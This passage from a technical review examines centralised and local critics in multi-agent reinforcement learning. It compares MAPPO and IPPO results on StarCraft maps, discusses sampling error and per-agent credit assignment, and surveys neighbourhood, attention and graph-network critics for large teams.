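Because the vectors differ, the critic gives agents slightly different values for the same state. A fixed vector could serve as an identifying number, which would make the method another way to add agent-specific input. Hu and colleagues argue that the critic cannot tell from the vector which agent it is evaluating. They got similar results when they shuffled the vectors between agents every 100 episodes, which supports their argument because shuffling would keep breaking any link between a vector and an agent.

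### Results on the harder maps

Hu and colleagues reported these median win rates, in per cent, on the nine SMAC maps classed as hard or super hard:

| Map | Vanilla MAPPO | IPPO | MAPPO, pruned features | MAPPO, noisy advantages | MAPPO, noisy values | IPPO, noisy values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
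| 5m_vs_6m | 25 | 87 | 89 | 85 | 89 | 87 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 93 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| MMM2 | 96 | 86 | 90 | 96 | 96 | 86 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 56 | 82 | 84 | 72 | 87 | 96 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 15 | 84 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 94 |
| corridor | 3 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 98 | 69 | 94 | 98 | 100 | 72 |
| Average | 64.9 | 88.8 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 91.9 |

The noisy versions of MAPPO did far better than the vanilla version, but the averages combine two very different groups of maps. On 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor, vanilla MAPPO averages 25% and IPPO 88%. On the other five maps, vanilla MAPPO averages 97% and IPPO 90%. So the global state did not harm learning on every map, and on 27m_vs_30m vanilla MAPPO led IPPO by 29 points.

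Hu and colleagues took the figures for IPPO and for MAPPO with pruned features from Yu and colleagues' paper, and trained the other teams themselves using the same group's PPO code. They used five runs per map. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, they report vanilla MAPPO's win rate as zero throughout training in the text but as 56% in the table.

### Whether policy overfitting explains the gap

In the table, vanilla MAPPO collapsed with teams of five, six and eight units and did very well with 27. This is the reverse of the expected pattern, since policy overfitting should get worse as more teammates contribute accidental reward.

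The mechanism also applies to IPPO. Suppose agent 2 scores one point with probability 0.8 in the current state, but with probability 0.2 on average across all states that look the same to agent 1. When agent 2 scores, a centralised critic with access to the state computes an advantage of 0.2, which raises the probability of agent 1's chosen action from 0.50 to 0.55. Agent 1's local critic computes an advantage of 0.8, which raises it to 0.69. Global information reduces the overfitting in this case, so the mechanism alone cannot explain why vanilla MAPPO does worse than IPPO.

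The noise is also too weak to cancel a teammate's luck. With $\alpha=0.05$ and a draw of $x^1=-1$, agent 1's mistaken advantage of +1 becomes 0.90, and the probability of its action rises to 0.71 instead of 0.73. Cancelling the mistaken advantage would take a draw of −19. In the pseudocode, $x^i$ is also one constant per agent, so it shifts the baseline without changing the average update. The noise must affect learning in some other way, perhaps by slightly encouraging or discouraging whatever an agent has just done.

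Noise in the critic's input also raised IPPO's average from 88.8% to 91.9%. Most of that gain came from 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z, where the win rate varies a lot between runs. On 5m_vs_6m and MMM2 the best noise level for IPPO was zero, so the results listed there for IPPO with noise are ordinary IPPO results. Hu and colleagues suggest that noise also protects IPPO from overfitting to its changing teammates, but a general benefit from noise would fit the results equally well.

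Tuning the noise for each map makes the small differences hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues set $\sigma$ for noisy-value MAPPO to 0 on MMM2, 3 on corridor, 8 on 5m_vs_6m, 10 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 1 on the other maps. Choosing the best of several noise levels on each map raises a method's average even if the noise has no effect. This could easily explain the two-point lead over MAPPO with pruned features, but not the rise from 3% to 100% on corridor.

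That version of MAPPO is the best evidence for another explanation, because it has no noise and its average of 93.4% still closes 28.5 of the 30.6 points between vanilla and noisy-value MAPPO. Vanilla MAPPO collapsed on the same four maps where Ellis and colleagues found that teams could not win without seeing the battle. This suggests that a critic without unit-specific features trains actors badly when they have to react to what they see, though four maps are a small sample.

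As further evidence of policy overfitting, Hu and colleagues report that noise helped most on the maps where it made the agents' values differ most, and that on 3s5z_vs_3s6z the vanilla actors quickly became less random while the noisy ones stayed exploratory for longer. Both observations also fit a critic that gives poor values early on, because actors trained on those values can settle on a policy too soon. Separating the two explanations would require varying the local features, the noise and the batch size independently. If policy overfitting is the cause, vanilla MAPPO should recover with large enough batches, even without noise or local features.

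### Sampling error as a cause of failure

Three years later, an experiment that reduced sampling error gave better evidence that chance can mislead actors. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) starts with a game in which two agents each choose A or B. Each earns 12 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they differ, the agent that chose A earns 0 and the other earns 6. When both choose at random, choosing A earns 6 on average and choosing B earns 4, so the average update moves the agents towards the best outcome, in which both choose A.

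Now suppose they play four times, and agent 1 chooses A, B, A, B while agent 2 chooses B, A, B, A. Each agent has used each action exactly as often as its policy prescribes. But A earned 0 every time and B earned 6, so both agents move towards B. The average payoff is 5, so with exact advantages the push towards A should be

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{7-5}{2}-\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1-3}{2}=1,$$

whereas in this sample it is $\tfrac12(-5)-\tfrac12(1)=-3$. Corrado and Hanna print 2 and −1 because of slips in the arithmetic, but the signs are right. If the agents choose independently, an agent's update points the wrong way in about 26% of such four-game batches. With 100 games the figure is about 1%.

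The example assumes exact advantages, so a better critic would not help. Corrado and Hanna instead change how the data is collected. During training, a central controller picks the agents' joint actions and favours combinations that have come up too rarely, so that the batch matches what the actors' policies would produce on average. The actors learn from this batch with an ordinary algorithm and act on their own after training.

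With MAPPO and 100 runs per game, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a grid world, 19 in a game where two agents push a boulder and 10 in a foraging game. In another version, each agent corrected only its own action frequencies. This gave little or no benefit in most games and lowered the success rate by 20 points in the grid world, which supports the claim that the errors are in the combinations of actions.

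Corrado and Hanna rescaled the rewards in some games so that the average update pointed towards the best outcome from the start. This separates sampling error from shadowed equilibria, but it also means the gains apply to tasks without shadowed equilibria. The controller must also choose among all joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. It can correct their frequencies in a state only when the agents return to a similar state.

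Yu and colleagues had already found in 2021 that MAPPO usually needs a minimum batch size. Smaller batches led to poor final performance, while larger ones often just made training less efficient. The same pattern appeared in their football scenarios, where MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm, so too few samples can hurt learning whichever critic the team uses.

### Giving each agent its own advantage

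If actors learn from their teammates' luck, one remedy is to give each agent credit only for its own action. COMA's counterfactual baseline does this exactly in the example of the two distant agents. Agent 1's choice does not affect the team's value, so its advantage is 0 and the probability of that choice stays at 0.50. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the team's advantage into one part for each agent and shows more generally that the teammates' parts only add noise to an agent's update.

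COMA uses one-step advantages, however, so it depends heavily on the accuracy of its critic. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) combines a counterfactual baseline with the many-step advantages that MAPPO uses. Its critic receives the state and the teammates' actions and estimates the team's value averaged over the agent's own possible actions. The agent's advantage is a weighted sum of this critic's prediction errors over time.

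They tested the idea by making one of three units in a simulated battle stop by mistake 5% of the time, and measured how much lower the estimators set this unit's advantage than its teammates'. They also recorded the win rates:

| Advantage estimator | Gap between teammates and the faulty unit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO's shared advantage | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| COMA | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Kim and colleagues, new data only | 0.05 | 0.60 |
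| Kim and colleagues, reusing older data | 0.13 | 0.63 |

MAPPO's gap is always zero because it gives all three units the same number. COMA identified the faulty unit better than MAPPO but won less often, so assigning blame correctly does not guarantee more wins when the estimates are poor.

In the larger comparison, with five runs per task, better credit assignment improved win rates moderately. Using only new data, the method won 47.5% of battles on 10m_vs_11m, compared with 36.4% for MAPPO, and 69.0% on a ten-unit SMACv2 task, compared with 63.5%. On 5m_vs_6m it won 8.8%, compared with 3.1% for MAPPO, but it won 93.7% when it also reused older data. Most of the improvement on the hardest tasks therefore comes from data reuse. Kim and colleagues did not include IPPO, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between IPPO and vanilla MAPPO is due to credit assignment.

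Researchers who train teams of language models face the same choice. *COSAC* (2026) illustrates its method with a single chosen example, in which four agents answer a multiple-choice question in turn, two correctly and two wrongly. A method with one shared reward gave all four an advantage of −0.016, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The paper's method gave the correct agents +0.040 and +0.138 and the others −0.109 each.

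Shared advantages are still common. *TeamFlowRL* (2026) uses a centralised critic of the global state and gives its one team advantage to every active agent. *s$^3$* (2026) uses no critic. Eight independent teams attempt the same problem, and every member of a team receives the same advantage, based on how far the team's reward was above or below the average of the eight. Behaviour equally common in successful and failed teams should then cancel out.

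With only eight attempts, the errors cancel only roughly. If four teams succeed and four fail, and one member of each team makes an irrelevant choice by coin toss, heads will be equally common in both groups only 27% of the time. Otherwise, the update reinforces either heads or tails. A shared advantage can still work if the training run contains enough problems for these errors to average out.

### New teammates and changing teams

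Overfitting to partners is a different problem, because more data from the same team does not fix it. Two agents that must meet on a grid can learn to wait in the north-east corner and succeed every time, but either agent will fail with a new partner that has learned to wait in the south-west.

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested IPPO for this kind of overfitting in a game where two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. They compared it with a scheme that trains agents with a rotating set of partners, which learn by three different algorithms. Then they replaced a teammate with one that had learned by a fourth algorithm. The table gives the average reward and its standard deviation:

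| Method | With usual teammates | With a new teammate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating partners | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |

IPPO's average did not fall when it was paired with the new teammate, so there is no sign that it had overfitted to its partners. LeRoy and Kolb also conclude that rotation gave no significant advantage, but they infer this from overlapping standard deviations, which is not a significance test. If the deviations describe single episodes, the 45-point lead would be twice its standard error with about 110 episodes per method. The rotating scheme also trained for nine million steps in total, compared with three million for IPPO, though each of its policies received three million.

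LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learning prevents overfitting because each agent's teammates keep changing during training. But teammates change in the same way when a team trains with a centralised critic, which LeRoy and Kolb did not test, so their results cannot show that a centralised critic makes agents more dependent on familiar partners. The limited evidence available suggests that it does not. In McAlinden and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar teammates, critics that also received those teammates' histories did as well as or better than more restricted critics.

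Saleh Abadi and colleagues worry that actors come to rely too much on the centralised critic and settle into coordination that they cannot sustain without it. In standard MAPPO, however, removing the critic does not change the actors' behaviour, because they already choose actions from local information during training. A centralised critic can still reinforce actions that were right only because of facts the agent could not observe, and the resulting policy updates vary with those facts.

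The method addresses this problem by training on the local estimate and switching to the global one when the two disagree. Removing the switching rule reduced returns most in the wildfire task, where agents and fires come and go during an episode. An agent's local view can suddenly become misleading there, and global information during training helped most.

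## Studies of scale: pooled states, neighbourhoods and graph networks

Most of the teams discussed so far had ten or fewer agents, and at that size a critic can receive every agent's features in one list. If each agent contributes 64 numbers, the critic has 320 inputs for five agents and 6,400 for 100. A first layer of 256 units then needs about 82,000 weights for five agents and 1.6 million for 100. MADDPG trains a separate critic for each agent, so with 100 agents the critics' first layers would need 164 million weights in total.

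The number of joint actions grows much faster. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions. A critic can take the actions as 50 extra inputs instead of having one output per combination, but it still has to learn the differences between combinations from very few examples, since a batch of 10,000 steps contains at most about 0.1% of them.

Concatenation also gives each agent a fixed place in the list. If two identical drones swap positions, the situation is effectively the same, but the critic receives different numbers. Ten interchangeable agents can be listed in 3,628,800 orders. An ordinary network has to learn from data that the order does not matter, and it cannot accept an eleventh agent.

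Team size alone does not determine whether a centralised critic helps. In StarCraft, MAPPO's clearest lead over IPPO was on 27m_vs_30m, the map with the most agents, whereas in Capture Target a centralised critic for only two agents fell behind when the grid grew.

### Shortening the critic's input

The simplest remedy is to leave most teammates out of the critic's input. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, changed MADDPG so that each critic receives the observations and actions of its own agent and the $K$ nearest teammates, sorted by distance. The number of agents in the input therefore does not grow with the team. The algorithm has to calculate the distance between every pair of agents at each step, but for 100 agents that is only 4,950 short calculations. In their timings, it needed less time per episode than MADDPG as teams grew,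 and the gap widened beyond 45 agents. A drawback of sorting is that the critic's input changes abruptly whenever two teammates swap ranks.

Averaging keeps every teammate and ignores their order. One small network turns each agent's features into a vector $x_j$, and the critic receives

$$X=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j.$$

The average of the agents' feature vectors has the same length for any team size, and swapping two agents leaves it unchanged. However, each agent's features have a weight of only $1/N$ in a team of $N$. If one agent's feature changes by 1, the average changes by 0.2 in a team of five and by 0.01 in a team of 100.

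A network can multiply the average by 100 to compensate, but this also magnifies the teammates' contributions. Suppose each agent's feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The teammates' part of the average then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N-1}/N$, which is 0.4 for five agents and about 0.1 for 100. Changing one agent's feature by 1 shifts the average by $1/N$, which is half of this background variation with five agents and a tenth of it with 100. Adding the vectors instead of averaging them gives the same ratios.

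*Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses such an average in the critic for a team whose members act at different times. The critic also receives the state and action of the agent it is evaluating, separately from the average, so averaging shrinks the teammates' contributions but not the agent's own.

Attention replaces the equal weights with learned ones. For each agent $i$, the network computes a query vector $q_i$, and for each teammate $j$ a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The result is

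$$z_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d+M_{ij}\big)}{\sum_m\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d+M_{im}\big)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, applied this formula to the actors of a team of wheeled robots and gave the team a centralised critic that also uses attention. The mask $M_{ij}$ is 0 for a teammate within communication range and $-\infty$ for one outside it, so distant robots get a weight of exactly zero.

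Attention reduces dilution but does not eliminate it. If one of three teammates has a score of 2 and the others have 0, the first gets a weight of 0.79. With 99 teammates, 98 of them scoring 0, its weight falls to 0.07. Restoring the original weight would require a score of about 5.9, so the network must learn to give the relevant teammate a higher score as the team grows. A mask that limits attention to a few neighbours avoids this.

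### How a graph critic computes a value

A graph neural network combines these ideas. The designer draws a link between agents that are close together, can communicate or affect each other, and the critic then works in four steps:

1. A shared network turns each agent's features into a vector $x_i$.
2. Each agent's vector is updated from its own value and those of its neighbours $\mathcal N(i)$. In the version Dolan and colleagues used, this is $x_i' = W_1x_i+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\alpha_{ij}W_2x_j$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and the $\alpha_{ij}$ are attention weights.
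3. The network repeats the update once per layer, with new matrices each time.
4. To obtain one value for the team, it averages the final vectors and passes the result through an output network. To obtain one value per agent, it applies the same output network to each agent's vector.

Suppose three agents stand in a line with features 4, 0 and 0, both matrices equal 1, and each agent weights its neighbours equally. After one layer, the features are 4, 2 and 0. After two layers, they are 6, 4 and 2. The first agent's feature affects the third agent's only in the second layer, because information travels one link per layer.

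The same matrices are applied to every agent, so the number of weights does not depend on the size of the team, and the order of the agents does not matter. But the final average in step 4 brings back the factor of $1/N$. A critic that outputs one value per agent avoids this factor.

### Influence that fades with distance

A critic can ignore distant agents if they hardly affect the rewards it predicts. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, proved that this holds in a broad class of networks, and gave road traffic, wireless links and epidemics as examples. In their model, each agent's next state depends only on its action and on its own and its neighbours' current states. Each agent's reward depends on its own state and action, and the team's reward is the average of these rewards. Each actor receives only its own agent's state.

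Influence therefore travels at most one link per step. Let $Q_i$ be the expected future reward of agent $i$ alone. An agent $\kappa+1$ links away cannot affect that reward for the first $\kappa+1$ steps, and by then discounting has multiplied it by $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$. So if two situations differ only in agents more than $\kappa$ links from agent $i$,

$$|Q_i-Q_i'|\le c\,\rho^{\kappa+1},\qquad \rho=\gamma,\quad c=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma},$$

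where $\bar r$ is the largest possible reward. Later work, such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), still starts from this property.

With a typical discount factor, the general bound is very loose. If $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, and the bound for a critic that covers three links is 96. A critic that always output 50 would be wrong by at most 50. Qu and colleagues obtained a much tighter bound for networks in which the effect of the starting state fades quickly. If that effect on each agent halves at every step, $\rho$ falls to 0.495, and the bound is about 2 for a critic that covers only its own agent and 0.24 for one that covers three links.

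Qu and colleagues built an algorithm on this result. Each agent learns a critic $\hat Q_i$ of the states and actions within $\kappa$ links, using ordinary one-step updates as if nothing else existed. The agent's actor then uses its neighbours' critics as well as its own, because its actions also affect their rewards. The multiplier in its update is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j\in N_i^\kappa}\hat Q_j,$$

where $N_i^\kappa$ is the set of agents within $\kappa$ links of agent $i$, including itself. With $\kappa=0$, this is an independent learner that cares only about its own reward. Increasing $\kappa$ thus changes two things at once, since the critic receives more information and the actor takes more agents' rewards into account. IPPO in StarCraft is different, because its local critics predict the whole team's reward.

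Qu and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches a flat point of the team's return, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\rho^{\kappa+1}$. The price is the size of the neighbourhood. If each agent has two states and two actions, a critic in the form of a table needs this many entries:

| Links covered | Agents, on a line | Table entries | Agents, on a square grid | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
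| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 5 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,024 | 13 | 67 million |
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 | 25 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ |

These numbers stay the same however many agents the network has. But if every agent is linked to every other, the whole team is within one link of each agent and the reduction is lost. A neural critic does not need the table, but its input still grows with the neighbourhood.

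Without discounting, influence need not fade. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) identifies a large class of networks in which it does. The condition is that the strengths with which an agent's next state can depend on each neighbour's state and on its own state and action add up to less than 1. For example, suppose that in an epidemic an infected person recovers with probability 0.3 per step and infects each of four neighbours with probability 0.05. The neighbours contribute 0.2 and the person's own state contributes 0.7, so the total is 0.9 and influence fades. If the infection probability is 0.1, the total is 1.1 and the theorem no longer applies, although influence may still fade.

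Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, added a second source of error. They considered critics that compress the neighbourhood into a fixed number of features, as practical critics do, and split the error of such a critic into two parts:

$$\text{total error}\ \le\ \underbrace{\text{error from ignoring distant agents}}_{\text{order }c\rho^{k+1}}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{error from limited features}}_{\text{may grow with }k}.$$

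A larger radius $k$ reduces the first part but can increase the second, because the same number of features must represent more agents. The best neighbourhood may therefore be smaller than the team, even when the simulator already provides global information.

A better neighbourhood does not remove shadowed equilibria. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two actions per agent in which exact updates can get stuck, as they do in the Climb Game.

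*Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) reports returns for several critic radii, with three runs each. Teams finished 5.1% below a reference value when critics used only each agent's own state (radius zero), and between 0.7% and 2.4% below it when critics covered one to three links. Most of the gain therefore came from including any neighbours in the critic. The paper warns that these runs do not isolate the effect of the radius, and other parts of the algorithm used neighbours' states even at radius zero.

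### Dividing the reward along the graph

Influence that fades with distance also suggests a way to assign credit. A single advantage for the whole team includes the noise from teammates that was described earlier. A critic trained only on the agent's own reward avoids that noise but leaves out the agent's effect on others.

Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a compromise. They first considered counting, for each agent, all the rewards it could possibly have influenced. On many graphs the number of such rewards grows so fast with time that discounting cannot keep the total under control. Their diffusion value function instead spreads each reward along the graph:

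$$V_D(S)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\Gamma^{t+1}R^t\ \Big|\ S^0=S\Big],\qquad \Gamma=\gamma AD^{-1}.$$

Here $R^t$ lists every agent's reward at step $t$. The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever one agent influences another, and every agent influences itself. The diagonal matrix $D$ contains the number of agents that influence each agent. Multiplying by $\Gamma$ once discounts each agent's reward and splits it equally among the agents that influence that agent.

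Suppose three agents stand in a line, each influences itself and its immediate neighbours, and agent 3 earns 6 points. Ignoring discounting, the credit depends on how long after the action the reward arrives:

| Arrival of the reward | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately ($\Gamma R$) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| One step later ($\Gamma^2R$) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Agent 1 gets no credit for the immediate reward, which it could not have influenced. It gets some credit for the later reward, because its action could have affected agent 3 through agent 2. The total is always 6, so the average of the agents' values equals the ordinary value of the team's average reward.

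The critic learns these values from the error $\Gamma\,[R^t+V_D(S^{t+1})]-V_D(S^t)$, which has one entry per agent, and each actor uses its own entry as its advantage. The paper's formula for multi-step advantages has $\gamma$ in place of $\Gamma$. This is probably a misprint, because the formula is said to reduce to the one-step error but does not.

The diffusion value is a substitute objective. A policy change that raises every agent's diffusion value also raises the team's value, which is the average of these values. But an actor that raises its own diffusion value may lower a teammate's by more, so the team's value can fall. On a fully connected graph, every reward is split equally among the agents, and the method becomes an ordinary critic of the team's reward.

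### Comparing the critics in experiments

Graph critics usually differ from ordinary critics in more than one way. They may receive different information, predict a different reward, use a different network or share features with the actor. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are easier to interpret if we identify which of these changed in each.

Rashwan and colleagues changed mainly the reward. In their firefighting task, fires spread between neighbouring houses, and each firefighter can go to any of a few houses. One firefighter lowers the fire at a house by one level, and two together put it out. All the teams used the same kind of actor, and all the critics were similar graph networks. They differed in which rewards they predicted:

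| Reward that the critic predicts | Average fire level |
|---|---|
| Spread by diffusion | 2.637 |
| The agent's own and its direct neighbours' | 2.713 |
| The agent's own | 2.964 |
| The whole team's | 2.983 |
| No critic | 3.01 |

Lower values are better, and the standard errors are at most 0.01. The critic of the team's reward was barely better than no critic and slightly worse than the critic of each agent's own reward. The methods in the first two rows did much better. Since the networks were similar, the ranking is good evidence that a large team needs credit assignment that follows the graph. It doesn't show much about local versus global information, because the critic of each agent's own reward was still a graph network over the team's state.

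The diffusion critic also did best in the paper's graph-colouring and wireless power tasks. Rashwan and colleagues trained the colouring policies on graphs of 5,000 nodes and tested them on graphs of 10,000, where the diffusion method still did best. A critic that concatenates features could not have run on the larger graphs without new weights. But the experiments did not include such a critic, so they do not show how much the graph architecture contributes at a fixed size.

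Jensen and Goppelsroeder kept the reward unchanged but limited each critic in their nearest-neighbour version of MADDPG to information from the two nearest teammates. They compared it with standard MADDPG on a task in which $N$ agents have to spread out over $N$ landmarks without colliding, using teams of three to nine agents. The two methods performed almost identically with three agents, but with more agents the restricted critics learned faster and reached higher rewards. This advantage was largest with five agents and then shrank. Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect the full critic to perform better eventually, once the restricted one lacks too much information.

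The three-agent result serves as a control because each agent's two neighbours are all of its teammates. Both critics therefore receive the same information, and they differ only in that the new method sorts it by distance. Sorting made no visible difference with three agents, so the gains in larger teams probably came from leaving teammates out.

Those gains do not show that distant agents are irrelevant, because the restricted critic still receives every agent's position. In the standard version of this task, each agent's observation lists the relative positions of all landmarks and teammates. It has 18 values with three agents and 54 with nine. With nine agents, the full critic receives 486 observation values, most of which repeat the same positions from different viewpoints, and the restricted critic receives 162. The restricted critic mainly lacks the velocities and actions of distant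 agents, so the experiment resembles Yu and colleagues' removal of duplicate features from MAPPO's critic more than a test of local information. The restricted critic's input also still grows with the team, because each observation does.

Jensen and Goppelsroeder found no significant difference in reward between the two methods on a second task, in which a team tries to mislead one adversary.

In *Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization* (2026), Salvatori, Vannella and colleagues changed both the information and the reward. In mobile phone networks, a phone switches to a neighbouring cell when that cell's signal is stronger by a certain margin, which operators can adjust for each pair of neighbouring cells. In this study, one agent controls the margin for each pair and chooses among seven settings. The simulated network copied part of central Manchester, with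 30 cells, 300 users and 64 agents, which gives about $10^{54}$ joint actions. The agents' shared reward is the total data rate.

All the teams used the same graph actor, and Salvatori and colleagues compared three critic designs:

| Critic | Information | Reward it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One centralised critic | Whole network | Total data rate |
| One centralised critic with several outputs | Whole network | Data rate of each site |
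| Four regional critics | Overlapping regions, two links in each direction | Data rate of each region |

The regional critics learned fastest and ended with the highest data rate. Salvatori and colleagues attribute this to better credit assignment, since a single total reward gives little information about which of 64 settings helped. The second design partly tests this explanation, because it divides the reward but keeps the global information. It performed worse than the regional critics, but it also divided the reward more finely, by site instead of by region. A centralised critic with one output per region would have shown whether the smaller input helped by itself. The results appear only as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

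A smaller test in the same paper compares neural network architectures, though in the actor and not the critic. Salvatori and colleagues trained two central controllers on a network of eight cells, giving both the state of the whole network. One controller used an ordinary neural network and the other began with graph layers. The graph version did better, especially on patterns of user movement that were absent from training. Both had the same information, so the gain came from the architecture.

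They also compared several kinds of graph layer in the distributed actors, with each actor's view fixed at two links. Layers that learn how much weight to give each neighbour consistently beat a standard graph convolution, which does not learn these weights. Extending the actors' view from two links to four shortened training from about 16,000 steps to 11,000, but two links were enough to solve the task.

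Jiang (2026), in *Shared Backbone PPO for Multi-UAV Communication Coverage with Connection Preservation*, compared critics for ten drones that provide a radio signal to 120 ground terminals. Each drone covers terminals within 15 units on a map of 200 by 200, and the drones must stay within 30 units of one another to keep their network connected. Some versions included a graph aggregator, which mixes each drone's features $x$ with those of the drones in range:

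$$h=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}x.$$

The learning curves settled at roughly these rewards:

| Critic | Without graph aggregator | With graph aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 380 | 400 |
| Global | 400 | 430 |
| Shares its first layers with the actor | 450 | 500 |

Global information added 20 points without the aggregator and 30 with it, while the aggregator added between 20 and 50. The shared design scored highest both with and without the aggregator, although its critic concentrates on one drone and its neighbours. In this task, therefore, how the network learned its features mattered more than the amount of information.

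The aggregator feeds the actor as well as the critic, so its gain cannot be attributed to the critic alone. The drones exchange observations during flight, which gives their policies more information after training too. The shared design differs from ordinary PPO in more than the critic's input, because only the critic's error trains the shared layers.

The reward also favours local critics. A drone earns 1 point for each terminal it covers and 0.1 for each one a teammate covers, and the total is divided by energy use, so a local critic can predict much of the drone's reward. Jiang does not report the spread between separately trained teams, so a difference of 20 points could be chance. Drones trained with the global critic also used the least energy.

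### Blurred features, missing links and long distances

Adding layers lets a graph critic cover more agents, but repeated averaging makes the agents' features alike. Suppose ten agents form a ring, and each layer replaces an agent's feature with the average of its own and its two neighbours' features. One agent starts at 1 and the others at 0:

| Layers | Feature of the first agent | Feature of the agent opposite |
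|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

After 20 layers the critic can hardly distinguish the agent that was different, which it must do to give the agents different advantages. Researchers call this loss of distinction over-smoothing. Real graph networks resist it by treating an agent's own features separately, through the matrix $W_1$ in Dolan and colleagues' update and the weight $\alpha$ in Jiang's. The four-link actors in the mobile network showed no sign of it.

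Attention can learn to ignore a useless link in the graph, but it cannot restore a missing one, because the mask sets that link's weight to zero. Distance is often a poor guide to which teammates are relevant. If several speakers and listeners from Lowe and colleagues' task shared one map, a listener's nearest neighbours might all be other listeners. Its critic would then receive no information from the speaker, the only teammate that observes the listener's target, and would lose the benefit of being centralised.

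An approximate graph can be good enough. In Rashwan et al.'s wireless tasks, every transmitter interferes with many others, so the true graph is dense. They used the sparse graph of communication links instead, and the diffusion critic still did best. Their method assumes a known, fixed graph. Dolan et al. and Xiao et al. rebuild the graph as agents move, which suits mobile robots but makes the critic's input depend on which agents are in range.

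Distant dependencies are the remaining weakness. A critic with two layers receives no information from agents three links away. In Find Treasure, a graph based on distance could cut the link between the agent on the switch and its partner beyond the door just when that link matters. More layers would extend the critic's reach, but would compress information from more agents into a vector of the same size. On a square grid, three layers cover 25 agents, whose 1,600 features must fit into one vector of 64.

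Spreading the reward has a similar drawback. On a long line of agents, when a reward arrives after credit has spread five times, an agent gets 51/243 of its own reward and 1/243 of the reward of a teammate five links away. Its update therefore weights its own reward 51 times as heavily as that teammate's. This removes a lot of noise if the two agents barely affect each other, but it also removes most of the signal if the teammate's success depends on the agent.
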